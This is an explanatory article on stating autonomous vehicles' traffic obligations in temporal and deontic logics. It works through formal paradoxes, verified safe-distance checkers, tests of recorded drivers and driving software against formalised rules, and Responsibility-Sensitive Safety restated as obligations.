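# Specifying what people expect of autonomous vehicles with formal logics of obligation

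## Background: expectations, norms and the logics that express them

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose driving system does the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. The people with a claim on how it behaves, whom engineers call stakeholders, include its passengers, other road users, lawmakers, police, operators and manufacturers. Most of their expectations exist only in ordinary language, in statutes, driving manuals and habit. Since the 1950s, philosophers and computer scientists have developed logics for reasoning about what ought to, may and must not happen, and about when things happen. Some researchers now use these logics to state driving expectations precisely enough for a program to check them.

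### One expectation, from need to check

The expectation that a car lets a pedestrian cross is a stakeholder need, which is an expectation as people voice it. Such a need may be vague and may conflict with what someone else wants (the passenger may be late). This one doesn't specify which pedestrians count, where they have to stand or what "lets" involves. An engineer who settles these points turns the need into a stakeholder requirement, a clear statement that somebody can verify. One such requirement could be that when a pedestrian is waiting at a marked crossing, the vehicle stays off the crossing until the pedestrian has reached the other side.

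The next step needs temporal logic, a logic whose operators express when something holds. Three operators go a long way:

- □p, "always p": p is true now and at every later moment.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later moment.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

Many papers write G and F for □ and ◇, an unlucky clash with the logic of obligation, where F stands for "forbidden". Versions with a clock add a number of seconds, so that an operator can mean "within five seconds". Now let w stand for "a pedestrian is waiting at the crossing", e for "some part of the vehicle is on the crossing" and c for "the pedestrian has reached the other side". With ¬ for "not" and → for "if ... then", the requirement becomes

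□(w → (¬e U c)).

This is a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to decide whether a given run of the system meets it. A monitor is a program that decides this by reading a trace, the recorded or simulated sequence of states of one drive. In a trace with one state per second, for example, the pedestrian arrives at the kerb in second 1, steps out in second 3 and reaches the far side in second 7, while the vehicle stops and then rolls onto the crossing in second 5. Starting from second 1, the monitor checks whether e occurs before c. It finds e in second 5 and reports a breach there. In model checking, an algorithm decides whether every possible run of a system model satisfies the formula, though the result is only as reliable as the model.

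The formula is stricter than most people would want. The until operator requires c to become true, which never happens if the pedestrian walks away, so a vehicle that waited faultlessly breaks the rule. A vehicle that is halfway over the crossing when the pedestrian arrives also breaks it. The engineer can define c to cover pedestrians who walk away, and w to count only those who arrive while the vehicle still has room to stop. But each change is a decision about what people expect of the car, and the sentence "let the pedestrian cross" does not specify those expectations.

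### Mission and norms

A vehicle that never leaves its garage satisfies the formula. The formula omits the mission, or the task of the trip, which might be ◇a, where a means "the vehicle has arrived". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, separate the mission from the vehicle's obligations, which constrain how it pursues the mission and which it might violate. Such rules are norms. They concern what someone ought to, may or must not do, and they still hold after someone has broken them. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a car that aims to halt at every stop sign but breaks the rule when its brakes have failed or when halting would plainly be dangerous.

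A system that learns from human driving will pick up many norms without anyone writing them down. But Shea-Blymyer argues that training data give the designer no direct way to enforce a norm, no principled route from a sentence of ordinary language to the trained behaviour, and no clear method for working out how norms interact. Designers can also put norms into a controller as weighted terms in the function it minimises. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that nobody can generally state, in terms people would recognise, how lowering one of the weights changes the behaviour. These objections are about how easily people can inspect a system, and they do not show that learned systems drive worse. A written specification is useful for learned systems too, because a monitor can check the trace against it without access to the workings of the planner, the software that chose the manoeuvre.

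### Legal requirements in late 2026

Regulators now ask manufacturers for evidence that their systems obey traffic law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles in certain uses, such as shuttles in a predefined area and automated valet parking. As adopted, it requires that the system "shall comply with traffic rules of the country of operation", and the manufacturer's file must describe how the company verified this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026. The amendment added provisions specific to valet parking and removed the limit on how many such vehicles a maker can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

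UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The rules require makers to demonstrate compliance with traffic rules. As of early December 2026, the UN regulation is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China are not party to the 1958 agreement, but the forum adopted identical rules under another one. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a catalogue of vehicle regulation documents, lists the two sets of rules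 as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

A maker could try to use test drives, rather than logic, to meet a demand for compliance, but somebody still has to decide what counts as compliance in each situation. A detailed list of such criteria can come close to a specification. For example, a test method that China presented to a UN working party in September 2025 covers 12 core driving tasks with 398 evaluation criteria, according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs.

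### Why "ought" is not "necessarily"

The symbol □ can mean more than "always". In the logic of necessity and possibility, □p means that p is true in every accessible world, roughly every way things could be. Linear temporal logic, the version most common in verification, takes the later moments of a single run as its worlds. One might also reuse □ for obligation and write "the car ought to change lanes" as □l.

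Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show the problem with reading necessity as obligation. Necessity implies truth, so □l → l is a law of the logic. If □ is read as obligation, this law means that every car does what it ought to do. Now suppose that □l holds but the car stays in its lane, so ¬l holds too. □l implies l, which contradicts ¬l. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the car may drive on the pavement. So we can't use the logic to work out what the car ought to do once it has broken a rule.

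The same authors list four sentences that people easily confuse: "the car will change lanes" (perhaps because it hits a slippery patch), "the car can change lanes", "the car sees to it that it changes lanes", and "the car ought to change lanes". No two are equivalent, and logics of agency add an operator for "sees to it that" to distinguish them.

How much this matters depends on the use. A monitor checks a trace against a formula and reports any failure. It never treats the formula as a fact, so a violation causes no contradiction. The problem arises when a vehicle or a court has to reason about what follows from a broken rule. Guido Governatori, a researcher in legal logic, made a broader criticism at a 2023 seminar, referring to work on business compliance. According to *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, he argued that linear temporal logic either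 cannot model some aspects of legal duties or gives results that contradict the expected legal outcome.

### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. Georg Henrik von Wright established it as a formal system in 1951. The version that grew out of his work, standard deontic logic, needs only one basic operator, O, and defines the other two from it:

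- Op: it ought to be that p.
- Pp, defined as ¬O¬p: p is permissible, because there is no obligation that not-p.
- Fp, defined as O¬p: p is forbidden, because it ought to be that not-p.

Op is true when p is true in every ideal world, a world in which all obligations hold. The actual world need not be ideal, so Op does not imply p, and a car can fail to stop without wrecking the logic. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, give the principles that the system adds to ordinary propositional logic:

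- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). Obligation carries over from p to q if it ought to be that p implies q.
- NEC: if p is a theorem of logic, then Op.

All three look harmless. They are nevertheless enough to produce the two best-known paradoxes of the field.

### A car that does not stop

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force because someone has broken another obligation. Driving involves many of them, such as warning other people and stopping after a collision. Roderick Chisholm found in 1963 that standard deontic logic cannot handle them. His example concerns a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, and it can be adapted to a car at a crossing. Let s stand for "the car stops" and h for "the car sounds its horn".

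1. The car ought to stop: Os.
2. It ought to be that if the car stops, it does not sound its horn: O(s → ¬h).
3. If the car does not stop, it ought to sound its horn: ¬s → Oh.
4. The car does not stop: ¬s.

Nobody finds these sentences inconsistent. Yet Os and O(s → ¬h) give O¬h by principle K, while ¬s and ¬s → Oh give Oh by ordinary inference. Principle D rules out having both, so the four formulas are inconsistent and, once again, anything follows.

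Rewriting the conditionals does not help. If sentence 2 becomes s → O¬h, it is true merely because the car does not stop, since "if" in classical logic is true whenever its first half is false. It would still be true if any other duty replaced silence. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) reject this "if" as a rendering of conditional duties for that reason in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*. Putting sentence 3 inside the operator, as O(¬s → h), causes a similar problem because the sentence then follows from Os alone, as does O(¬s → q) for any q.

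Later logics therefore give conditional obligation an operator of its own. O(h/¬s) reads "given that the car does not stop, it ought to sound its horn". Lennart Åqvist's systems, which Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, take as their basis, rank worlds from better to worse and count O(h/¬s) as true if the car sounds its horn in all the best worlds in which it does not stop. Rank the possibilities at the crossing like this:

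| Rank | Does the car stop? | Does it sound its horn? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 (worst) | no | no |

In the best world overall, the car stops without sounding its horn, so Os and O(¬h/s) are both true. In the best of the worlds where the car fails to stop, it sounds its horn, so O(h/¬s) is also true and the contradiction no longer arises.

One drawback of Åqvist's systems is that the fact ¬s and the conditional duty O(h/¬s) do not yield the plain duty Oh. Os and O(¬h/s) do yield O¬h, which is poor guidance for a car whose brakes have just failed. Ciabattoni and her co-authors read O¬h as the duty that holds with no information about the situation, and add a separate operator for the duty that facts bring into force. In the crossing example, the duty to sound the horn takes effect if O(h/¬s) holds, the car does not stop, it could have stopped,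 and in failing to stop it could either sound the horn or stay silent. The operator also carries a label for the fact that triggered the duty. A vehicle seems to need such an operator, and the label would help anyone who later asks why it sounded its horn.

Gupta and colleagues instead use answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver lists the sets of facts compatible with given rules and constraints. They treat an obligation as a constraint on which sets are acceptable, and switch it off once the program has established that someone has violated the obligation. In the crossing example, the car's failure to stop disables the obligation to stop and leaves one acceptable outcome, in which the horn sounds. They also point out that attaching times to the duties cannot resolve every version of the paradox, because some versions do not involve time, such as this one: there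 ought to be no dog; if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign; if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign; there is a dog.

The encoding is simple, but it blurs the difference between violating a norm and being exempt from it. That difference matters on the road, where a police officer mostly needs to know which of the two occurred. Gupta and colleagues use the same switch for a true exception, in which the table rule against eating with one's fingers does not apply to asparagus. In defeasible logic, a stronger rule can defeat the conclusion of a weaker one, and Shea-Blymyer reports a similar worry that it may become impossible to tell whether someone violated a norm or had permission to ignore it. Other systems accept that the vehicle will sometimes have to break a norm, and they rank the norms so that it picks the lesser violation.

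### Stop, or drive on

Ross's paradox arises from a single obligation. In the original example, the duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. For the car, let s stand for "the car stops" and d for "the car drives straight over the crossing". "If s, then s or d" is a theorem of logic, so NEC gives O(if s, then s or d). Principle K then takes us from Os to O(s or d), so a car that ought to stop also ought to stop or drive straight over.

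One can defend the inference from Os to O(s or d), since a car that drives over the crossing without stopping still violates Os. But if a compliance report listed O(s or d) separately, it would count that car as meeting the obligation. In ordinary speech, "stop or drive on" also means that the car may do either.

Engesser and Ciabattoni block the inference by allowing only simple contents inside O, so that an obligation to do "s or d" is not a formula. But traffic law contains duties of this form. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent give a simplified version of one from a motor vehicle statute, which requires drivers in poor visibility to use low-beam headlights, front fog lights or both. An engineer working in the restricted language could introduce one simple proposition, "adequate lights are on", but the choice of lights would then be part of that proposition's definition, outside the logic.

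### Permission by silence and permission by grant

Ciabattoni and her co-authors keep the "or" in the headlight rule and add three permissions: to use both kinds of light, only the headlights, or only the fog lights. They need these permissions because in Åqvist's systems an obligation to do one thing or another does not imply permission to choose between them.

Permissions of this kind are strong, meaning that someone has expressly granted them. The permission that standard deontic logic defines as ¬O¬p is weak, meaning only that there is no prohibition. If no rule covers flashing the headlights to wave a pedestrian across, the vehicle has weak permission to do so. A sign that lets drivers turn right at a red light gives strong permission, as an exception to a ban. If a city later forbids the flashing, the weak permission disappears. But if it forbids all driving through red lights and overlooks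 the sign, the new ban conflicts with the strong permission, and someone has to decide which prevails.

Weak permission is also risky in software. In Gupta and colleagues' encoding, something is permissible if the program cannot derive its opposite. If an engineer leaves out a traffic rule, the program treats everything that only this rule prohibited as permitted, and its output does not show that a rule is missing.

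### What counts as a safe gap

All these logics start from propositions that are true or false, but the facts must come from elsewhere. Suppose a rule allows a vehicle to merge only into a safe gap, written □(m → g) with m for "the vehicle merges" and g for "the gap is safe". The formula is exact, but it can be hard to decide whether g is true. Wyner and Sartor (2025), in their workshop call *Normative Autonomous Vehicles*, give "safe gap" as an example of a concept that is open-textured and depends on context. Legal terms such as "safe" or "reasonable" are open-textured because nobody has settled in advance how they apply to new cases.

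A designer can define a safe gap as two seconds, which is about 28 metres at 50 km/h and 72 metres at 130 km/h, and a monitor can check either distance. But two seconds is less safe on ice than on a dry road, and a gap that suits a small car may not suit a long truck. A formula over speeds and braking distances follows the circumstances better, but it requires assumptions about how hard other drivers will brake. The designer can also leave g unanalysed and let some other component, or a person, decide when it is true. The specification is then faithful to the law but checks very little by itself. More measurement will not settle the choice between these options, because it depends on a decision about what "safe" should cover.

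The new regulations contain both sorts of term. Where no specific traffic rule applies, the 2022 EU regulation caps the combined horizontal acceleration of vehicles with standing passengers at 2.4 m/s², which a monitor can test directly. But it adds that exceeding the limit "might be appropriate", for instance in an emergency. It also requires "appropriate distances" from other road users, without giving a figure in that clause. At the UN, a proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the "competent and careful human driver", the yardstick for the safety level, as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that Britain proposed in April 2026 to reword the guidance on "unreasonable disruption" of traffic, to clarify that a vehicle joining from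 a ramp or waiting to turn does not breach the rule just because other drivers have to adjust their speed.

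## German and international traffic rules in temporal logic

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that many countries use as the basis of their traffic law, requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop, but it gives no figure for that distance. Since 2015, researchers at the Technical University of Munich have been turning this rule and some German ones into formulas. Their first concern was liability. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff argued that if engineers can prove that a vehicle always obeys the traffic rules, nobody can hold it responsible for a collision. This argument works only if the formulas match the law, which is difficult to achieve.

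### Deriving the safe distance

Suppose one car follows another. The follower drives at speed v and brakes at b, the leader drives at speed w and brakes at c, and the follower needs r seconds to react. The follower covers v·r before it starts to brake and another v²/2b before it stands still. The leader covers w²/2c. So the follower stops behind the leader if the gap at the start is larger than

d = v·r + v²/2b − w²/2c.

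For two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with equal brakes, the two braking distances cancel, so a reaction time of one second makes d 30 m. The German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54 m. The extra 24 m allows for a follower with weaker brakes or a slower reaction. With the same one-second reaction time, d is about 54 m if the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower at only 5.6 m/s². With equal brakes, d is 54 m if the reaction time is 1.8 seconds.

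Comparing where the two cars would stop is not always enough to find a safe distance. If a follower at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² with no reaction time, and the leader at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 m. But with a gap of 10 m the cars collide after about 1.4 seconds, because the follower catches up while both are still moving. The gap has to be larger than 12.5 m to avoid a collision.

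*A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) analyses when a braking car hits a braking car ahead of it, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof written in it. The paper distinguishes three cases. If the follower stops short of the leader's starting position, the cars don't collide. If its stopping point is level with or beyond the leader's, they do. If it lies between those two positions, the outcome depends on whether the follower catches up on the way. The paper combines these cases into a checker and proves that it accepts a gap exactly when the two cars never touch. It sets the reaction time to zero, on the ground that an autonomous vehicle reacts almost instantly. A year later, *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues) added a reaction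 time, which raised the number of cases to five.

### What the proof covers

The proof connects a program with a definition. Isabelle generates the checker's code from the definitions it has verified, which leaves little room for programming errors. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) published the proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection, under the title of the 2016 paper.

The proof does not establish that a court would understand "safe" as the 2016 paper defines it. The paper acknowledges that readers still have to trust its specification of a safe distance, which models two vehicles in one lane, each braking at a constant rate and as hard as it can.

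If the reaction time r is set to zero and both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the required distance d is also zero, so the checker accepts a gap of half a metre at 108 km/h. Few people would call that gap safe, even though the theorem is correct.

### Overtaking

The 2017 paper takes up a paragraph on overtaking in the German traffic code, the Straßenverkehrsordnung (StVO). A driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anyone following, must return to the right lane as soon as possible, and must not obstruct the vehicle being passed. Rizaldi and colleagues separate two tasks. In what they call codification, they write the sentences in linear temporal logic and leave words such as "overtaking" unanalysed. In concretisation, they define those words through positions, speeds and lane boundaries. The codified rules, slightly reworded, are:

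- □(begins overtaking → safe distance to the rear)
- □(starts to merge back ↔ safe to return)
- □(finishes overtaking → safe distance to the rear)

The first formula replaces "endanger" with the safe distance derived above. It seems stricter than the court decisions and commentaries cited in the paper, which allow a driver to pull out even if the driver behind then has to slow down, provided that this driver can do so safely. If the overtaking car drives at 30 m/s and the car behind it in the left lane at 40 m/s, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 8 m/s², as in the paper's own example, the safe distance is about 84 m. But if the second driver only has to slow to 30 m/s, braking gently at 3 m/s², 27 m is enough. At some distances between 27 m and 84 m, the formula may therefore forbid lane changes that the courts allow.

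The authors ran the monitor on a simulated manoeuvre from an existing controller for autonomous vehicles. The manoeuvre violated only the second formula, because the car did not merge whenever it was safe to do so. When they weakened "↔" to "→", the manoeuvre satisfied it, but the weaker rule only forbids returning too early, so a car could stay in the left lane forever. The authors suggest a logic with durations, which could allow the driver a certain time to return.

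The original formula also has a defect that a time allowance alone would not fix. Under the paper's definitions, "starts to merge back" is true only at the instant the car touches the lane divider again. The gap normally stays safe after that instant, so the two sides of "↔" then differ in truth value, and even a car that returns at the first safe moment breaks the rule. The paper's theorems are about the checkers for lanes, overtaking and distance, so proving them can't reveal this kind of mistake.

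### Motorway rules with a clock

Metric temporal logic is a version of temporal logic whose operators can be limited to a time interval. In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues used it to formalize nine German motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drawing on the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first collected the legal requirements and restated each rule in precise ordinary language that lawyers could check, then defined the predicates and wrote the formula.

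Their rule on distance contains an exception. If another car squeezes into the gap, the driver behind has done nothing wrong and needs time to fall back. For one other vehicle, let l stand for "both vehicles occupy the same lane", f for "the other vehicle is in front", c for "the other vehicle is cutting in" and g for "the gap is larger than the safe distance". The rule is

□((l ∧ f ∧ ¬once[0,3](c ∧ previously ¬c)) → g).

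The part in the inner brackets is true at the moment a cut-in begins, when c is true but was false one step earlier. "Once[0,3]" means "at some moment in the last three seconds". (The paper's symbol for "once" is O, which deontic logic uses for obligation.) If a car starts to cut in at second 10, the rule does not require a safe gap to that car until after second 13.

During those three seconds, a monitor returns "true" whether the vehicle falls back or accelerates towards the one that has just cut in. It also returns the same value for a vehicle that keeps its distance and for one that the exception excuses. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke (2022) study such exceptions and distinguish them from violations. They also point out that a monitor can only test what the sensors record, so a predicate such as "overtakes"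 must be derived from positions, orientations and speeds.

Three seconds is one of many numbers that the law does not state in this form. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, extended the work to German intersections in 2022 and needed more of them. Here are some from both papers:

| Expression | Threshold |
|---|---|
| braking "abruptly" with no vehicle ahead | harder than 2 m/s² |
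| "only slightly higher speed" when passing slow traffic on the right | less than 20 km/h faster |
| "congestion" | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| impeding the traffic flow | at least 54 km/h below the applicable limit or recommended speed |
| stopping at a stop sign | standing still for 3 seconds, less than 1 m before the line |
| not endangering a vehicle with priority | among other things, out of its path at least 1 second before it arrives |

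The papers call these values user-defined parameters, so anyone can replace them. But the values don't appear in the formula, and some lawyers and safety engineers object that formalised law hides assumptions in this way.

### Ordinary drivers against the formulas

Once a rule is written as a formula, anyone with recordings of traffic can check whether drivers follow it. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways that follows each vehicle for several seconds. They left out the rule on vehicles joining from a ramp because the recordings contain no ramps.

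| Rule | Share of vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 37.1% |
| Speed limits | 22.1% |
| No unnecessary braking | 5.1% |
| No faster driving than traffic on the left | 0.8% |
| No impeding of traffic | 0.2% |
| No stopping; no U-turns or reversing; emergency lane | 0% |
| At least one of these | 63.4% |

The 2016 safe-distance checker had given a very different result. When Rizaldi and colleagues ran it on 3.9 million data points from 45 minutes of traffic on US Highway 101, it accepted 99.74% of them. That figure is a share of data points, whereas the German figure is a share of vehicles, and a vehicle fails if it is too close even once. The American test also assumed a reaction time of zero, so almost any gap passed when the two cars were driving at similar speeds. Allowing for measurement errors reduced the share of data points that the checker could confirm as safe to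 as little as 90.92%.

For speeding, the German figures fairly clearly reflect bad driving rather than a bad reading of the law. The limit is either the number on the sign or the 80 km/h that the paper applies to trucks, and the rule's other speed conditions only matter at around 180 km/h with the values chosen in the paper.

The distance results are harder to interpret. The parameters were lenient, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the leader. For two cars at 30 m/s, this gives a safe distance of only 11 m, about a fifth of the rule of thumb. Anyone who follows more closely than that at a steady speed is tailgating on any reading of the law. But the required distance grows quickly when the follower is faster. A car at 126 km/h that comes up behind a truck at 80 km/h needs about 48 m. If its driver waits until 40 m before changing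 lanes, the car briefly breaks the rule and counts as a violator. Some people would call that poor driving and others normal overtaking. The published totals do not separate such cases from tailgating, so we can't tell from the 37% how often people drive dangerously close.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked the stop-line rule on recordings of two German intersections from the inD dataset, and about 90% of vehicles kept it. Most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, so at least about a fifth of those that did must have broken the rule. The authors explain that drivers rolled through slowly, or stopped on or just beyond the line. Rolling through breaks the law as written, because the sign requires drivers to stop. But a driver who stops properly for two seconds also breaks the formula, although the legal description they quote for the sign mentions no duration.

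One could learn more by rerunning the monitor with different thresholds. If most violations disappear when three seconds is reduced to one, the problem was probably the threshold, and otherwise it was probably the drivers. Ordinary drivers' behavior is also some evidence of what a vague word such as "abruptly" means, though it can't excuse breaking a posted limit.

### Measuring how badly a rule fails

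A monitor that outputs only "true" or "false" does not distinguish a gap that is 10 cm too short from one that is 20 m too short. Signal temporal logic works on real-valued signals such as speed and distance, and it can give each formula a degree of satisfaction, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. For "the gap is at least 30 m", the degree is the gap in metres minus 30. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest degree over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. If a car's gap measures 40, 34, 27 and 31 m at four successive moments, the degrees are 10, 4, −3 and 1, so "always at least 30 m" has a degree of −3.

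Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, consider this useful for requirements such as a "sufficient" distance, because it supplies a margin. The margin does help distinguish a near miss from a gross violation, but it is measured from the 30 m, and somebody still has to choose that figure. Joining two rules with "and" also means comparing, say, a distance 3 m too short with a speed 2 km/h too high. The result depends on the units unless an engineer decides how many km/h of excess speed are as bad as one metre of missing distance.

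### Driving software against the formulas

Researchers have also used this kind of formula to test driving software. Many earlier simulator tests checked only whether the vehicle arrived without hitting anything, so a car that ran red lights could pass. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, wrote 24 Chinese traffic laws in a language based on signal temporal logic and tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Their program runs a simulated scenario, checks the trace against the laws and uses the result to construct the next scenario, aiming to find as many different ways of breaking each law as it can. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the generated tests ended in accidents. In one test, the car had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed the junction on red. Since the program searches for failures, these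 numbers do not measure how often Apollo breaks the law in ordinary traffic.

They also depend on how the law is interpreted. Article 38 of the Chinese regulations allows vehicles to turn right at a red light if they do not hinder anyone. In LawBreaker's formula, a car that wants to turn right at a red light, with nobody in the way who has priority, must start moving within two time steps. Temporal logic has no operator for permission, and the formula turns the permission into a duty, so a car that cautiously waits for green obeys the article but violates the formula. *ROMAN* (2026), a later testing system, reproduces this formula, including the duty to move, as its example of how to formalise a law. *ROMAN* adds a weighting of laws by the severity of breaking them, using official penalties (six demerit points for running a red light in China) as a baseline.

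*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, a test-scenario generator that found more speeding and red-light violations in Apollo than an earlier tool, DoppelTest, and slightly more stop-sign violations. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) moved compliance monitoring from the simulator to field tests, where their system ran onboard and checked compliance while the vehicle drove.

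These tests cover only the rules that somebody has formalised. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll found no comprehensive formalised set of traffic rules in the literature. LawBreaker covers 24 laws, while Jian and colleagues count 310 separate provisions in four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard. They use a language model to derive requirements from these provisions because writing formulas by hand takes too much work. However, such translations still contain many mistakes. The best method tested in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) got 15 of 20 rules from German court decisions right.

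## An industrial safety model restated as obligations

Manufacturers such as Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology subsidiary, have also written rules for autonomous vehicles. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. They argued that test mileage alone could never show that a car is safe enough. Human drivers have about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per hour, and they expected society to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that rate would take some 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

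RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others. Drivers can't guard against everything, since on a wide road nothing they do will stop the surrounding cars from hitting them. They have to assume that other people stay within reasonable limits. RSS puts numbers on those limits, and it has five rules:

1. Never run into the car in front.
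2. Never cut in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way, because others have to give it.
4. Take extra care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The calculations cover one pair of cars at a time. Each pair has a safe distance along the road and another across it. The first comes from a variant of the braking formula in the previous section. A situation is dangerous when the cars are closer than the safe distance in both directions. If one car was following the other when the situation became dangerous, the follower may accelerate a little during a short response time, and must then brake at a set rate or harder until the distance is safe again. The car in front must not brake harder than a set maximum. Similar limits on sideways movement apply to cars that were side by side.

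Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove by induction that no cars collide if all of them respond in this way. Every dangerous spell begins at a safe distance, which is by definition long enough for the response to work. For the rule on following distance, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. These proofs depend on the limits, so there may be a crash if the car in front brakes harder than the assumed maximum. Raising the maximum makes this less likely, but the follower then has to treat every car ahead almost as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors want regulators to set the values.

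These rules are about how cars move. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas restate some of them in a deontic logic to work out what follows from treating them as obligations.

### A logic of what an agent ensures

The logic is Dominance Act Utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Horty set out in his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*. It represents time as a tree of possible futures, where a moment is a point in the tree and a history is one complete branch. An action at a given moment is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. If a car brakes, that rules out the histories in which it keeps its speed, but many others remain because everyone else on the road still has choices to make.

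The main operators are as follows, with α for the agent:

- [α cstit: A], "α sees to it that A": A is true in every history that α's action leaves open. (The c stands for the logician Brian Chellas.)
- [α dstit: A], "α deliberately sees to it that A": the same, but A must also be false in some history that was possible at that moment. Nobody deliberately sees to something that was going to happen anyway.
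- ⊙[α cstit: A], "α ought to see to it that A": every optimal action available to α guarantees A.

The logic determines which actions are optimal using a value function, which assigns a number to each history. One action dominates another if, for each combination of the other agents' choices, every history under the first action is worth at least as much as every history under the second, and the same does not hold with the two actions swapped. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it.

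Suppose a car is following a truck. The car can brake or keep its speed, and the truck can hold its speed or brake. Each combination leads to one history, with these values:

| | Truck holds its speed | Truck brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | 8 | 5 |
| Car keeps its speed | 4 | 0 (collision) |

Braking is the car's better action whether the truck holds its speed (8 against 4) or brakes (5 against 0), so it dominates and is therefore the only optimal action. No history in which the car brakes contains a collision, so the car ought to see to it that there is no collision.

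If the 4 is raised to 9, perhaps because the designer cares more about arriving on time, keeping speed becomes better if the truck holds its speed, while braking is still better if the truck brakes. Neither action dominates, so both are optimal, and the car is no longer obliged to avoid a collision, even though keeping speed may end in one. Lowering the collision's value from 0 to minus a million would not restore the obligation, because keeping speed would still be better if the truck holds its speed.

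This happens because dominance ignores probabilities. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses a variant called Expected Act Utilitarianism, in which the optimal action has the highest expected value. If the truck brakes with probability p, braking is worth 8 − 3p and keeping speed is worth 9 − 9p. The car then ought to brake if p is above one sixth and keep its speed if p is below it. If a collision were worth minus a million, the threshold would be about one in a million, so the size of the harm does affect the obligation in this version. In both versions, though, the obligation depends on numbers that somebody has to choose.

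The definition also produces unintended obligations, because anything true in all optimal histories becomes obligatory. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, mention a constraint on the motor's energy consumption that might become a duty in this way. If braking always wakes a sleeping passenger, the car in the first table ought to wake the passenger. Ross's paradox also returns, since an action that guarantees A also guarantees "A or B".

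### The rules as formulas

For rule 1, let φ stand for "the car collides with the car ahead". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas offer two versions:

- ⊙[α cstit: ¬φ]: the car ought to see to it that there is no such collision.
- ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]: the car ought to see to it that it does not deliberately bring one about.

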